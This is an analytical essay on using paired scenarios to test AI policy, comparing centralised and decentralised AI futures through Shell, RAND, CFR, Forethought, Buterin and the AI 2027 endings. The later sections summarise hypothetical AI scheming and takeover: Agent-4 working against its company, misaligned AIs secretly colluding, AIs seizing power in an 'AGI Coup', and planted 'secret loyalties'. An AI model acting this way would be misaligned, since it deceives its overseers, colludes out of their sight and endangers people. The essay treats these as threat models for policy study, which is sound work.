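# Paired scenarios of centralised and decentralised AI futures as a test of policy

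## What paired scenarios are and why they are written

Paired scenarios are two accounts of the future that differ on a chosen point, so that readers can compare their consequences. People write them when they must choose a policy before they know what kind of world it will apply to. The technique comes from scenario planning, which began in military research and French government planning in the 1950s. The oil company Shell brought it into business. Some writers on advanced AI now use paired scenarios to compare a future in which a few actors control the most capable systems with one in which many do.

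Governments already argue about whether to restrict open-weight models, which are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. If highly capable open-weight models spread quickly and criminals use them for fraud and cyber-attacks faster than anyone can repair the damage, a restriction looks prudent, and the earlier the better, because nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have copied. If instead three companies own every capable system that is not open-weight and rent out access on their own terms, the same restriction shields those companies from their only serious competition, and outside researchers lose their best way of examining how such systems work. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), includes both concerns and treats openness as a trade-off for policymakers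 to weigh.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, imagine that the atomic bomb of 1945 had instead become possible in the early 1930s, during the Depression, when extremist governments were gaining ground and Japan was seeking dominance in Asia. They are fairly confident that the following decades would have looked drastically different, though they decline to say how. The thought experiment proves little about AI in particular, but it explains why advice about a technology needs to state the future it assumes.

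### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold from stated assumptions, whether or not that course is the most likely one. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is. "There is a 30 per cent chance that open-weight models will match the best closed ones by 2028" is a forecast, and anyone can check a series of such forecasts against events. "Suppose that open-weight models catch up, and hospitals and armies start to run their own" is the beginning of a scenario, which needs a believable chain of causes but not a probability.

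In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found more than two dozen definitions of "scenario". Some writers use the word for a picture of an end state, others for a chain of events leading to one. The chain matters more for testing policy, because laws affect what happens on the way to the end state.

Giving up probabilities is a loss, because a planner with a trustworthy distribution over AI futures could simply pick the policy with the best average result. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for central banks, where scenarios supply narratives without probabilities and statistical distributions supply probabilities with little economic interpretation. The case for scenarios rests on deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value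 of outcomes. AI policy plausibly involves all three kinds of disagreement. Experts dispute whether cheap copying will erode the lead of the largest developers, give widely different dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work), and disagree about whether concentrated power or widespread misuse would be worse. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, from the American research institute RAND, advises planners in such conditions to consider many scenarios and look for strategies that are robust across them.

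Pierre Wack, the economist who led scenario work at Shell in the 1970s, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. The world usually changes slowly, so projecting the recent past usually works, and managers come to rely on forecasts that then fail when they matter most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. This example shows that forecasts can fail at turning points, but not whether people who use scenarios do any better.

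Scenarios also differ in purpose. Bishop and his co-authors cite a typology by the Swedish researcher Lena Börjeson and colleagues, in which exploratory scenarios describe what can happen and normative scenarios describe how a specific target can be reached. Writers of exploratory scenarios start from the present and follow causes forward, while writers of normative ones start from a desirable future and work back to the steps that would produce it, which foresight practitioners call backcasting. Amory Lovins's two energy paths of the 1970s were a pair with a built-in preference for one of them. A government can use an exploratory pair to decide what to do whichever future arrives, and a normative pair to decide which future to aim for.

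Authors can easily move from using paired scenarios as a test to using them to argue for one future. In a history of its own scenario practice, Shell (2013) notes that it almost always refrains from naming a better future. In 2008, however, it published Scramble, in which governments look after their own energy supplies until it is too late, and Blueprints, in which coalitions of interests speed up regulation and low-carbon technology, and then publicly backed Blueprints. Readers can learn a good deal from that pair about why Shell preferred one future, but they should be more cautious about treating it as an even-handed test.

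### The method in five steps

The procedure is short enough to set out in full, with the open-weight question as a running example.

1. Choose the axis, the uncertainty on which the scenarios will differ. It should matter to the policy in question, and nobody should be able to settle it in advance. In the example the axis is who controls the most capable AI: a few actors in the centralised scenario, many independent ones in the decentralised scenario.

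2. Fix the common ground. The authors decide what the scenarios will share, for instance the end date, the pace of technical progress and the laws in force at the start. Whatever both scenarios take for granted is a shared assumption, and comparing them cannot test it. If both stories have AGI arriving by 2035, their agreement on a policy is no guide to a world in which it does not arrive.

3. Write both stories, with causes. In the centralised one, perhaps, the cost of training rises until only three companies can pay it. In the decentralised one, cheaper methods let hundreds of groups catch up.

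4. Derive policy conclusions from each story separately. A reader of the centralised story will probably want open-weight models as a check on the three companies, and will like compulsory audits, since there are only three firms to audit. A reader of the decentralised story may favour restricting the most dangerous models and will doubt that auditors could reach every developer. Either reader would pay to repair the software that hospitals and power grids depend on.

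5. Compare the conclusions. Repairing critical software is a candidate for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, by a stated measure. Restricting open-weight models is a contingent policy, good in one scenario and poor or harmful in the other.

Most of the difficulty is in the second and fourth steps. If the technology advances faster in one story than in the other, the author has varied two things at once and cannot tell which of them produced the difference in the conclusions. An author who has already decided which policy should win can also write stories that lead to it.

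### Why two stories, and not one, three or four

The usual objection to a single story is that people read it as a prediction. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Herman Kahn (1967), the RAND strategist who made scenarios famous, told critics who found scenarios misleading that nobody should use one to make predictions. Publishers have repeated the warning ever since, presumably because they expect the misreading. It appears in Shell's *New Lens Scenarios*, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* and Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*. Adding a second story makes the same point without a disclaimer, because the two cannot both come true. Experiments would be needed to show whether this changes what readers believe.

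A second story can also reveal assumptions hidden in the first. Wack gives the best example. In 1972 most Shell managers assumed that demand would keep growing and that the company would go on drilling, refining and ordering tankers to meet it. His team wrote this belief out as a scenario, which they called the "three-miracles" scenario, and listed what it required. Every oil province would have to yield reserves that Shell's own exploration staff gave a 30 per cent chance of finding in any one province. (If the provinces were independent, the chance that three would all succeed would be under 3 per cent.) Producing countries would have to pump oil to suit their customers and leave the proceeds in the bank to lose value. And because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no war in the region, no accident and no unexpected peak in demand.

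Wack, who commissioned this second group of scenarios, says it won top management's attention because it exposed and discredited the assumptions many managers had relied on. He also admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres then acted on what they had heard.

The argument against using three scenarios also comes from Shell. For *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the company's scenario work. They report that the planners began with sets of six or seven scenarios and were commonly using three by the mid-1970s, when they found that managers picked the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 two became the norm, partly because people could remember two. Although this account comes from insiders (Wilkinson had worked on the scenario team and Kupers had been a Shell executive) and no one measured the effect,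 it is plausible.

Wack himself thought the ideal number of scenarios was three, according to a profile of him, *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001). One would continue existing thinking, to show how fragile it was, and the other two would describe different worlds. He objected to three scenarios along a single dimension, such as a low, a medium and a high oil price. He also warned that managers given one optimistic and one pessimistic story will split the difference. That seems right, and it means that using two scenarios doesn't by itself stop readers from averaging them. Someone who reads a centralised and a decentralised AI scenario as the ends of a scale will conclude that the industry will be moderately concentrated, and will plan for that. The pair is useful only if the stories are driven by different causes, so that a halfway point between them has no obvious meaning. Wilkinson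 and Kupers also warn against pairing a plainly good future with a plainly bad one, since there is "nothing to learn in heaven" and nobody wants to visit hell.

Many consultants write four scenarios, one for each quadrant formed by crossing two uncertainties. If one axis is control of AI (few or many) and the other is its capability (modest or transformative), one quadrant is a world in which a few companies dominate an unremarkable technology. A pair built on control alone could easily miss that world. Bishop and his co-authors describe this matrix as the field's default technique and regret that most practitioners know no other. They credit it to Wack, but Wilkinson and Kupers say that it was never core to Shell's practice and owes its popularity to Peter Schwartz, who ran the Shell team in the early 1980s and later promoted the matrix as a consultant.

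Wack's own account supports Wilkinson and Kupers. While at Shell's French company, he did combine two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil regime, to get four scenarios. Describing each in as much detail as a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and the exercise led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". He kept what he had learned about how the uncertainties interacted and moved on to another design.

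Using four scenarios instead of two also raises the number of comparisons from one to six, and in two of those, the diagonals of the matrix, both axes change together. A careful pair is easier to interpret but leaves out more futures, and several groups writing on AI have preferred wider coverage. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, citing deep uncertainty as the reason.

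### From Kahn to Shell's pairs

In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) trace scenario planning to the French government, RAND and the American military in the 1950s. Kahn wrote alternative paths to nuclear war for the US Air Force. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett (2014) stresses that Kahn meant them as strictly hypothetical and attached no probabilities. Later American practitioners did attach probabilities, while the French school asked what ought to happen. Wack, who knew Kahn's work, and his colleague Ted Newland did neither and asked only that a scenario be plausible.

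In September 1972 Wack presented Shell's top management with six scenarios, which he drew as a river forking into two streams, each with three tributaries. He later called six "far too many". One stream included an oil supply crisis in 1975. The method made its reputation when the Arab embargo came in October 1973 and crude oil rose from about $2.50 to $11 within weeks.

Shell's later pairs came closer to the contrast between centralised and decentralised futures that now interests writers on AI. In 1989 the company set Global Mercantilism, a world of protectionism and regional rivalry, against Sustainable World, in which the environment dominates the agenda. Its 2013 pair was about who holds power. In Mountains, those who already have influence keep it, which brings stability and some far-sighted planning but also slow growth and little social mobility. In Oceans, power is devolved and reform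 lifts the economy, but social cohesion sometimes weakens and much policy stalls. Shell later added a third scenario, Sky, as Carbon Brief's *In-depth* records.

The AI cases include the larger British, Canadian and Centre for Future Generations sets and one true pair, AI Pathways. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers this pair for critique and stress-testing. One scenario is Tool AI, in which people keep capable AI limited in autonomy and use it as an instrument. The other is d/acc, a term coined by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, for speeding up defensive technology that is decentralised and democratic.

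## Why the contrast is between centralised and decentralised AI

A government unsure whether AGI will arrive in five years or fifteen can prepare for the earlier date and, if AGI comes later, lose mostly money. Uncertainty about who will control AI is harder to plan for, because the worst dangers arise when control is either very concentrated or very dispersed. A few actors with sole control of the most capable systems could use them to seize power, or to lock it in so that nobody can take it back later. If thousands of actors have such systems, some will misuse them, others will skimp on safety to keep up with competitors, and there may be no way to get everyone to stop. Reducing the number of actors makes misuse and racing less likely but makes it easier to seize power.

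### Two policies that cut both ways

A limit on open-weight models keeps capable systems from some people, which also gives an advantage to whoever still has them. Careful drafting can reduce this conflict but probably can't remove it. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, looks back at SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of any model that cost over $100 million to train (or over $10 million to fine-tune). Many critics called the bill a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because the threshold exempted all but the most powerful models, but he thought the bill was tied too closely to the technology of the moment. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since trained a state-of-the-art model for only $6 million.

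Cost thresholds tend to fail when they are most needed. While training is expensive, they cover the few companies that can afford it, and misuse by thousands of small groups is less of a worry. Once training is cheap enough for those groups to build capable models, the models fall below the threshold. A flat ban on publishing parameters would avoid this problem, but most people could then legally use a capable model only by renting one from its owner.

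Buterin prefers to rely on liability. He would place it first on users, who decide what an AI does. He accepts that some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so the companies that build AI and offer it as a service may have to be liable too. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Power companies and laboratories would then have a reason to secure their systems, whoever built the AI. That rule looks useful in both centralised and decentralised worlds, though it penalises victims and does nothing about harm that requires no hacking.

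A single national AI project raises the same conflict on a larger scale. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that they describe as rough. They looked at racing, concentration of power and security against theft.

A merger would remove the pressure on Western developers to race each other. The gain may be small, because regulation could also reduce that pressure, and competitors sometimes raise standards by scrutinising each other's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous moment and still stay ahead. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade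 Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A pause might also be hard to justify in a project that politicians had founded to beat China.

The paper's claims about power are more definite. With no rival project, fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. It would be easier to plant secret loyalties, hidden dispositions that make an AI serve one person or faction. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else, and it would be closer to the American president. All of this would raise the risk of a coup. Centralisation could make theft either easier or harder, since one project has fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them with, but also attracts more serious attacks.

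Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but is very uncertain about this. The authors say they could be wrong if nobody can secure several projects well enough, or if China lacks the chips to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who put it at 50 per cent, and thought a merger would substantially reduce racing, could accept most of their reasoning and still want a single project.

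Part of the appeal of a national project is the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND, argue that an all-out race driven by this belief is a serious risk to American security. They propose a strategy of "AGI Rideout", in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and builds defences against AI-enabled attack, without trying to win the race. If this strategy could work, merging every project into one would be much less urgent.

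### One controller or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments for central control. He uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could solve problems, especially arms races, that independent states handle badly because each fears that the others will cheat. It might still use its power badly, and Bostrom does not claim that every singleton would be good.

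*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose anyone could have built a nuclear weapon from common materials. Even if almost everyone were deterred, a few people among billions would want to use one, and each could destroy a city. Only much stronger preventive policing and global governance could then protect civilisation. Bostrom sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. He offers it to show what full protection might take, and recognises how useful such a system would be to a tyrant.

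Buterin replies that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He points out that research funded by major governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He thinks militaries are the most likely builders of a catastrophic AI system, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. The Covid example is weak support for his argument, because the origin of the virus remains in dispute and one central body's poor performance doesn't show that many independent ones would have done better. His point about militaries is harder to answer, because a central authority that exempted them would leave the worst risk in place.

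Buterin's alternative is d/acc, after which Foresight Institute named one of its two scenarios. He argues that free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy, and that when attack is easier, the result is usually a period of general conflict followed by rule by the strongest. People who want to keep power dispersed should therefore speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as clean indoor air, vaccines that any modern medical facility can produce from open instructions, and secure software. Bostrom's black ball is a case in which no such defence exists or it comes too late.

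The objection Buterin found most compelling is that nobody will finish building the defences in time if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. Although he is a leading advocate of decentralised defence, he would accept a central means of slowing AI, provided that no single body controlled it. If liability turned out to be insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One way would be to fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military, all sign an authorisation every week. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so nobody could use the system to switch off a rival's hardware and keep their own running.

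A different argument for many controllers concerns the AIs themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, ask readers to suppose that one in ten superintelligent AIs has values aligned with humanity's. If a single AI becomes dominant, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may be able to keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They acknowledge the main objection, that the AIs might fight one another for a long time and people would be casualties. AIs trained by similar methods may also share faults. If they are all aligned or all misaligned, a large population offers little more protection than a single system.

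Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether a world of many AIs would last. In their simplest model, the first AI attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second survives only if its defence is ready by then. Let *A* be the time needed to prepare an attack, *D* the time needed to prepare a defence, and *L* the second AI's lag behind the first. The first AI wins whenever *A* < *L* + *D*. If the attack takes ten days to prepare, the lag is six days and the defence takes five, the first AI wins because its attack is ready a day before the defence. They give the example of someone who expects the lag to be months but expects attack and defence to take days. On the probabilities they assign to this person, the chance that one AI comes to dominate is at least 92 per cent.

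The model is crude, since it assumes that every AI seeks power, attacks at once and cannot bargain. Still, it shows that a stable decentralised future would need quick defences and a short lag between developers. Buterin's defensive technologies would help with the first. To shorten the lag, Forethought suggests making the leading project sell its competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

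Supporters of multipolar AI, a world with many independent AI systems, also have to explain how so many actors would cooperate. Some hope that personal AI agents will find trading partners, negotiate and check that the other side will keep its word, so that cooperation needs no central broker. Others point to encryption that would let organisations train a shared model without revealing their data, though it is not currently practical for large AI systems.

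### Who should make the rules

Central control of AI differs from central regulation of AI, though people often discuss them together. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of treaties to examine how far coordination, oversight and regulation should sit under a single global institution. They take no position on who should build the technology.

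Historically, a strong central body has had some clear advantages. The World Trade Organization has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental governance has no equivalent centre, and the results can be contradictory. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, even though they are potent greenhouse gases. Scattered institutions also make it harder for poorer states and civil society groups to participate, because they cannot send experts to every meeting.

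Central institutions are slow to build, however, and negotiations lengthen as membership grows. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target and may fail to adapt when the problem changes. Central institutions also face a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for instance, weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join.

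Cihon and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the institution is designed, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. Forethought similarly judges that the choice between one AGI project and several matters much less than the difference between good and bad versions of either. If so, paired scenarios that contrast one project with many vary the less important factor, unless the author also gives both worlds institutions of similar quality.

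### The parts of centralisation

"Centralised" can describe at least five features of a world with advanced AI, and they need not go together.

| Feature | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | One to three build the most capable models | Dozens do |
| Access to models | Owners decide who may use them | Anyone can download, run and alter them |
| Ownership | One government owns the leading project | Many private or public bodies own projects |
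| Computing power | A few firms or countries hold most of it | Many hold enough of their own |
| Rules | One body sets them for everyone | Each country or region sets its own |

If a single company published the parameters of its best model, development would still be concentrated but access would be open. Dozens of companies could also build capable models and publish none of them. Access is usually the feature that matters for policy on open-weight models, while the number of developers may be what matters for competition policy.

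Ownership deserves separate attention because the remedies for its abuse depend on who the owner is. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an earlier RAND paper, describes one future in which American companies lead with little regulation and another in which the American government nationalises AI, perhaps together with allies. A few organisations hold the technology in both. The public could look to the state to restrain the companies in the first future, but in the second the state itself would need restraining. Other arrangements mix private and state ownership. For example, a later Forethought series on an international AGI project includes an "Intelsat model", based on the international satellite organisation, which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure.

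The economics of AI can separate these features too. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), a study of what the AI market might mean for Europe, builds four scenarios from two questions: whether customers will be able to swap one AI model for another, and how expensive a competitive model will be to develop. Models could be interchangeable even if few companies can make them, though people often assume otherwise. In the "Brent Crude AI" scenario, AI models resemble crude oil, which is much the same whoever sells it, yet only very large companies can afford to drill for it. Customers would switch easily between suppliers, and companies that build applications might do well, but training and running models would still take so much capital that only a few giant firms could produce them.

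In the other three scenarios, the concentration is elsewhere. Under "Generic AI", models are interchangeable and cheap to build, like medicines after their patents expire. European businesses no longer suffer from Europe's lack of a leading AI developer, but they still run their models on the largest cloud companies' infrastructure and on foreign hardware. Under "Specialized Frontiers", capital matters less, and firms with proprietary data in a particular field have the advantage. "Big AI" is the familiar future in which each generation of models costs more than the last and only the largest technology companies can keep up. Providers of chips and computing power benefit in all four scenarios.

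A regulator who judged centralisation by the number of model developers would therefore miss much of it. Gahntz recommends some measures that would help across all or most of the scenarios, including making systems interoperable, lowering the cost of switching between cloud providers, using public procurement strategically, and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. These measures address companies' market power and would do little about terrorists or a military coup, which lie outside the two questions he asks.

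### RAND's eight futures

Several studies have made centralisation a separate axis. The most systematic is a RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., July 2025). Pavel, Ke and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose centralisation because interviewees regularly named it as an important influence on the outcome, and because American policy can affect it, for example by controlling exports of advanced chips. They crossed it with four geopolitical results.

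| Result | Several actors race (decentralised) | One actor leads (centralised) |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the New '90s scenario, American companies develop AGI in close partnership with their government. AI proves much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development and decides not to let the technology spread. Other countries fall more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in applying it, perhaps because export controls deny them chips or because tight security prevents theft. The United States then holds a position like the one it had after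 the Cold War, and it decides who gets access and on what terms.

In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China each try and fail to deny the other the means of building AGI. AGI remains so expensive that only large firms and states can develop it. The two countries end up with roughly equivalent systems, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Autonomous ships, aircraft and cyber-weapons add to the tension around Taiwan and the South China Sea, where a miscalculation could start a war. The rivalry also makes it hard to cooperate on safety. The suggested policies for this scenario are more openness about AGI development and unofficial talks between experts from the two countries.

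Export controls may help to secure the American lead in the New '90s, but in Cold War 2 the effort to deny resources achieves little. In a third scenario, Mushroom Cloud Computing, they add to the danger because China sees the United States pulling ahead, regards the loss of advanced chips as economic strangulation, and considers taking Taiwan by force. A planner who had read only the New '90s would probably overrate export controls.

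However, the two stories differ in who benefits as well as in how centralised AI is. One is centralised and favours the United States, and the other is decentralised and favours its adversaries. Comparing the New '90s with the Multilateral Coalition, in which several countries develop AGI and the United States still benefits, would keep the outcome the same. But another assumption would still change, because AI favours attack in the New '90s and neither attack nor defence in the Multilateral Coalition. Pavel and colleagues are open about this, since they give the advantage to attackers as their reason for having the government take control.

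The results also leave out one of the main dangers of centralised AI. The axis measures power between countries, so an American dictatorship armed with AGI would count as a gain for the United States. In the New '90s, the authors assume that policymakers find ways to govern AGI safely, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt a single project would manage. A takeover does occur in the AGI Coup, but there the AIs themselves seize power. That scenario is classed as centralised even though several companies are racing in it, which suggests that the authors use "centralised" to refer to more than the number of developers.

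Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development. The eight stories cannot establish this, because the researchers deliberately wrote one centralised and one decentralised story for each outcome. Support for the claim has to come from the interviews. The researchers say they chose extreme outcomes over probable ones, and that the scenarios may reflect the technical interests of the AI experts who made up most of their interviewees.

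### How far experts disagree

A year later the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts where they expected the world to be on this axis by 2035. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, used two sliding scales. The first ran from two or three actors able to build frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) to dozens able to do so independently. The second ran from common international rules with enforcement to a separate framework in each major country. Together the scales give four possible worlds: Contested Hegemony (few developers, fragmented rules), Fragmented Multipolarity (many developers, fragmented rules), Regulated Bipolarity (few developers, common rules) and Inclusive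 Governance (many developers, common rules).

Respondents largely agreed about the rules, with more than 80 per cent expecting fragmentation. They were split on the number of developers, with 46 per cent expecting concentration and 54 per cent expecting diffusion. Only 10 per cent placed their answer in the middle fifth of the scale, and the rest clustered towards the two ends.

CFR suggests that the split reflects two incompatible views of the technology. Some experts expect more computing power, more data and larger models to continue improving AI, which would keep frontier models expensive. Others expect new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Brandt and Segal add that respondents may just have understood "diffusion" differently.

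Even specialists draw the line between centralised and decentralised AI in different places. RAND classes the Cold War 2 scenario, in which two countries have AGI, as decentralised, while on CFR's scale two or three actors mark the extreme of concentration. The same world could therefore support opposite conclusions about "decentralised AI", depending on which definition the reader uses.

The result also depends on the sample, which CFR recruited from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent lived in North America, 41 per cent were 65 or older and only 17 per cent worked mainly in AI or computer science. The share expecting concentration fell with age, from 61 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 to 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. About 57 per cent of the 129 respondents aged 35 to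 64 expected concentration, so the small overall majority for diffusion comes from the oldest group. The survey is better evidence that informed people disagree than of which side is right.

Respondents also said which events would change their estimates. More than 65 per cent thought that a major open-source release at the frontier would spread capabilities, and more than 60 per cent thought that nationalising a leading laboratory would concentrate them. They evidently expect both of the policies at the start of this section to affect how centralised AI becomes. A binding international treaty would concentrate capabilities, according to 43 per cent, and more than 70 per cent thought it would make governance more coherent, so some respondents seem to expect that common rules would also mean fewer developers.

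Averaging the answers about developers would produce a world that hardly any respondent expects. Most respondents agree that the rules will be fragmented, so they mainly disagree about whether to expect Contested Hegemony or Fragmented Multipolarity. Those two worlds have the same kind of governance but different numbers of developers, which makes them a more natural pair than the New '90s and Cold War 2.

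## What differs between the two scenarios and what is held fixed

RAND's New '90s and Cold War 2 scenarios differ in two ways at once, which makes them hard to compare. Paired scenarios can avoid this problem as experiments do, by changing one thing at a time, although in a scenario the writers decide what happens. Suppose that two scenarios share every premise except the number of companies building advanced AI, and only the one with many companies ends in disaster. This shows that the writers think having many companies is dangerous, though it doesn't prove that they are right, and critics then know which step of the reasoning to examine. If the scenarios also differ in how well governments respond and how hard AI is to control, even the writers may not know which assumption produced the disaster.

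Authors should hold premises fixed, but not consequences. If having more companies leads to fiercer competition for customers, and that competition makes companies release products sooner, the earlier releases belong only in the decentralised scenario. Making the release dates match would remove part of the effect that the pair is supposed to reveal.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The best-known recent example is probably *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately, so the work is partly a forecast, but 2027 was only the single year they thought most likely for AGI, and their median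 dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

By September 2027 OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI that does research better than any human, and the company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The two stories are identical until the committee votes. It votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members switching sides would reverse the result.

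| After the vote | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Stays in use and designs its own successor | OpenBrain shuts it down and returns to older models |
| Safety research | Quick fixes, which fail | Dozens of outside experts join, and a new training method works |
| American rivals | No forced merger | The government closes five rival projects and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power |
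| Secret deal between American and Chinese AIs | Both AIs are misaligned | Only the Chinese AI is misaligned |
| Result by 2030 | A single AI has no rival and kills humanity | People survive under a world government that the United States controls |

For some of the differences, this is an almost perfect one-change design. The vote leads directly to the shutdown of Agent-4 and, a little less directly, to the merger. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent by slowing down, so the President tries to protect the American position by concentrating computing power in one company.

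The happy ending depends on an assumption about how hard alignment is. The vote gives researchers time to look for a way of aligning the AI, but it can't ensure that one can be found in that time. In the story they have an aligned system by January 2028, about three months after the vote. If they had needed ten years, slowing down for a few months would probably have ended much as the race did. Alignment could be just as easy in the race ending without changing the outcome, because nobody there seriously attempts it.

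Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, repeatedly asking what seemed most plausible next. They then wrote the slowdown ending from "roughly the same premises" because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They note that this was harder, since they were trying to reach a good result from a difficult starting point. The race ending is thus an exploratory scenario, while the slowdown ending is closer to a normative one. The two endings therefore differ in the method used to choose events as well as in how the committee voted.

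The pair shows how a slowdown might save humanity, but it is weaker evidence that a slowdown would. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms considers the race ending the only realistic path and complains that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and his co-authors themselves call the slowdown ending's technical assumptions optimistic. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend the rest of the ending as a plan. They made their recommendations later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which starts from a similar timeline, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains.

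### Which ending concentrates control more

Control among people is more concentrated in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent when it absorbs its rivals' resources. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, so ten to twenty people control the most capable American AI. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, regards this "extreme consolidation of power" as a less than desirable part of the ending, according to its article *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025).

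The answer is different if AIs count as controllers. In the race ending, control is about as centralised as it can be, because the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which serves their interests and has no rival. In the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AIs also design a Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between them, but people still control the American side. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power to Congress and the public or keeps it for good, and treats both outcomes as plausible.

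One ending of *AI 2027* has both a slowdown and a government-led merger, and the other has neither, so comparing them can't show what the merger contributes. A reader could easily mistake the endings for a pair of centralised and decentralised scenarios and conclude that centralising AI makes it safer, because people survive in the ending with the merger.

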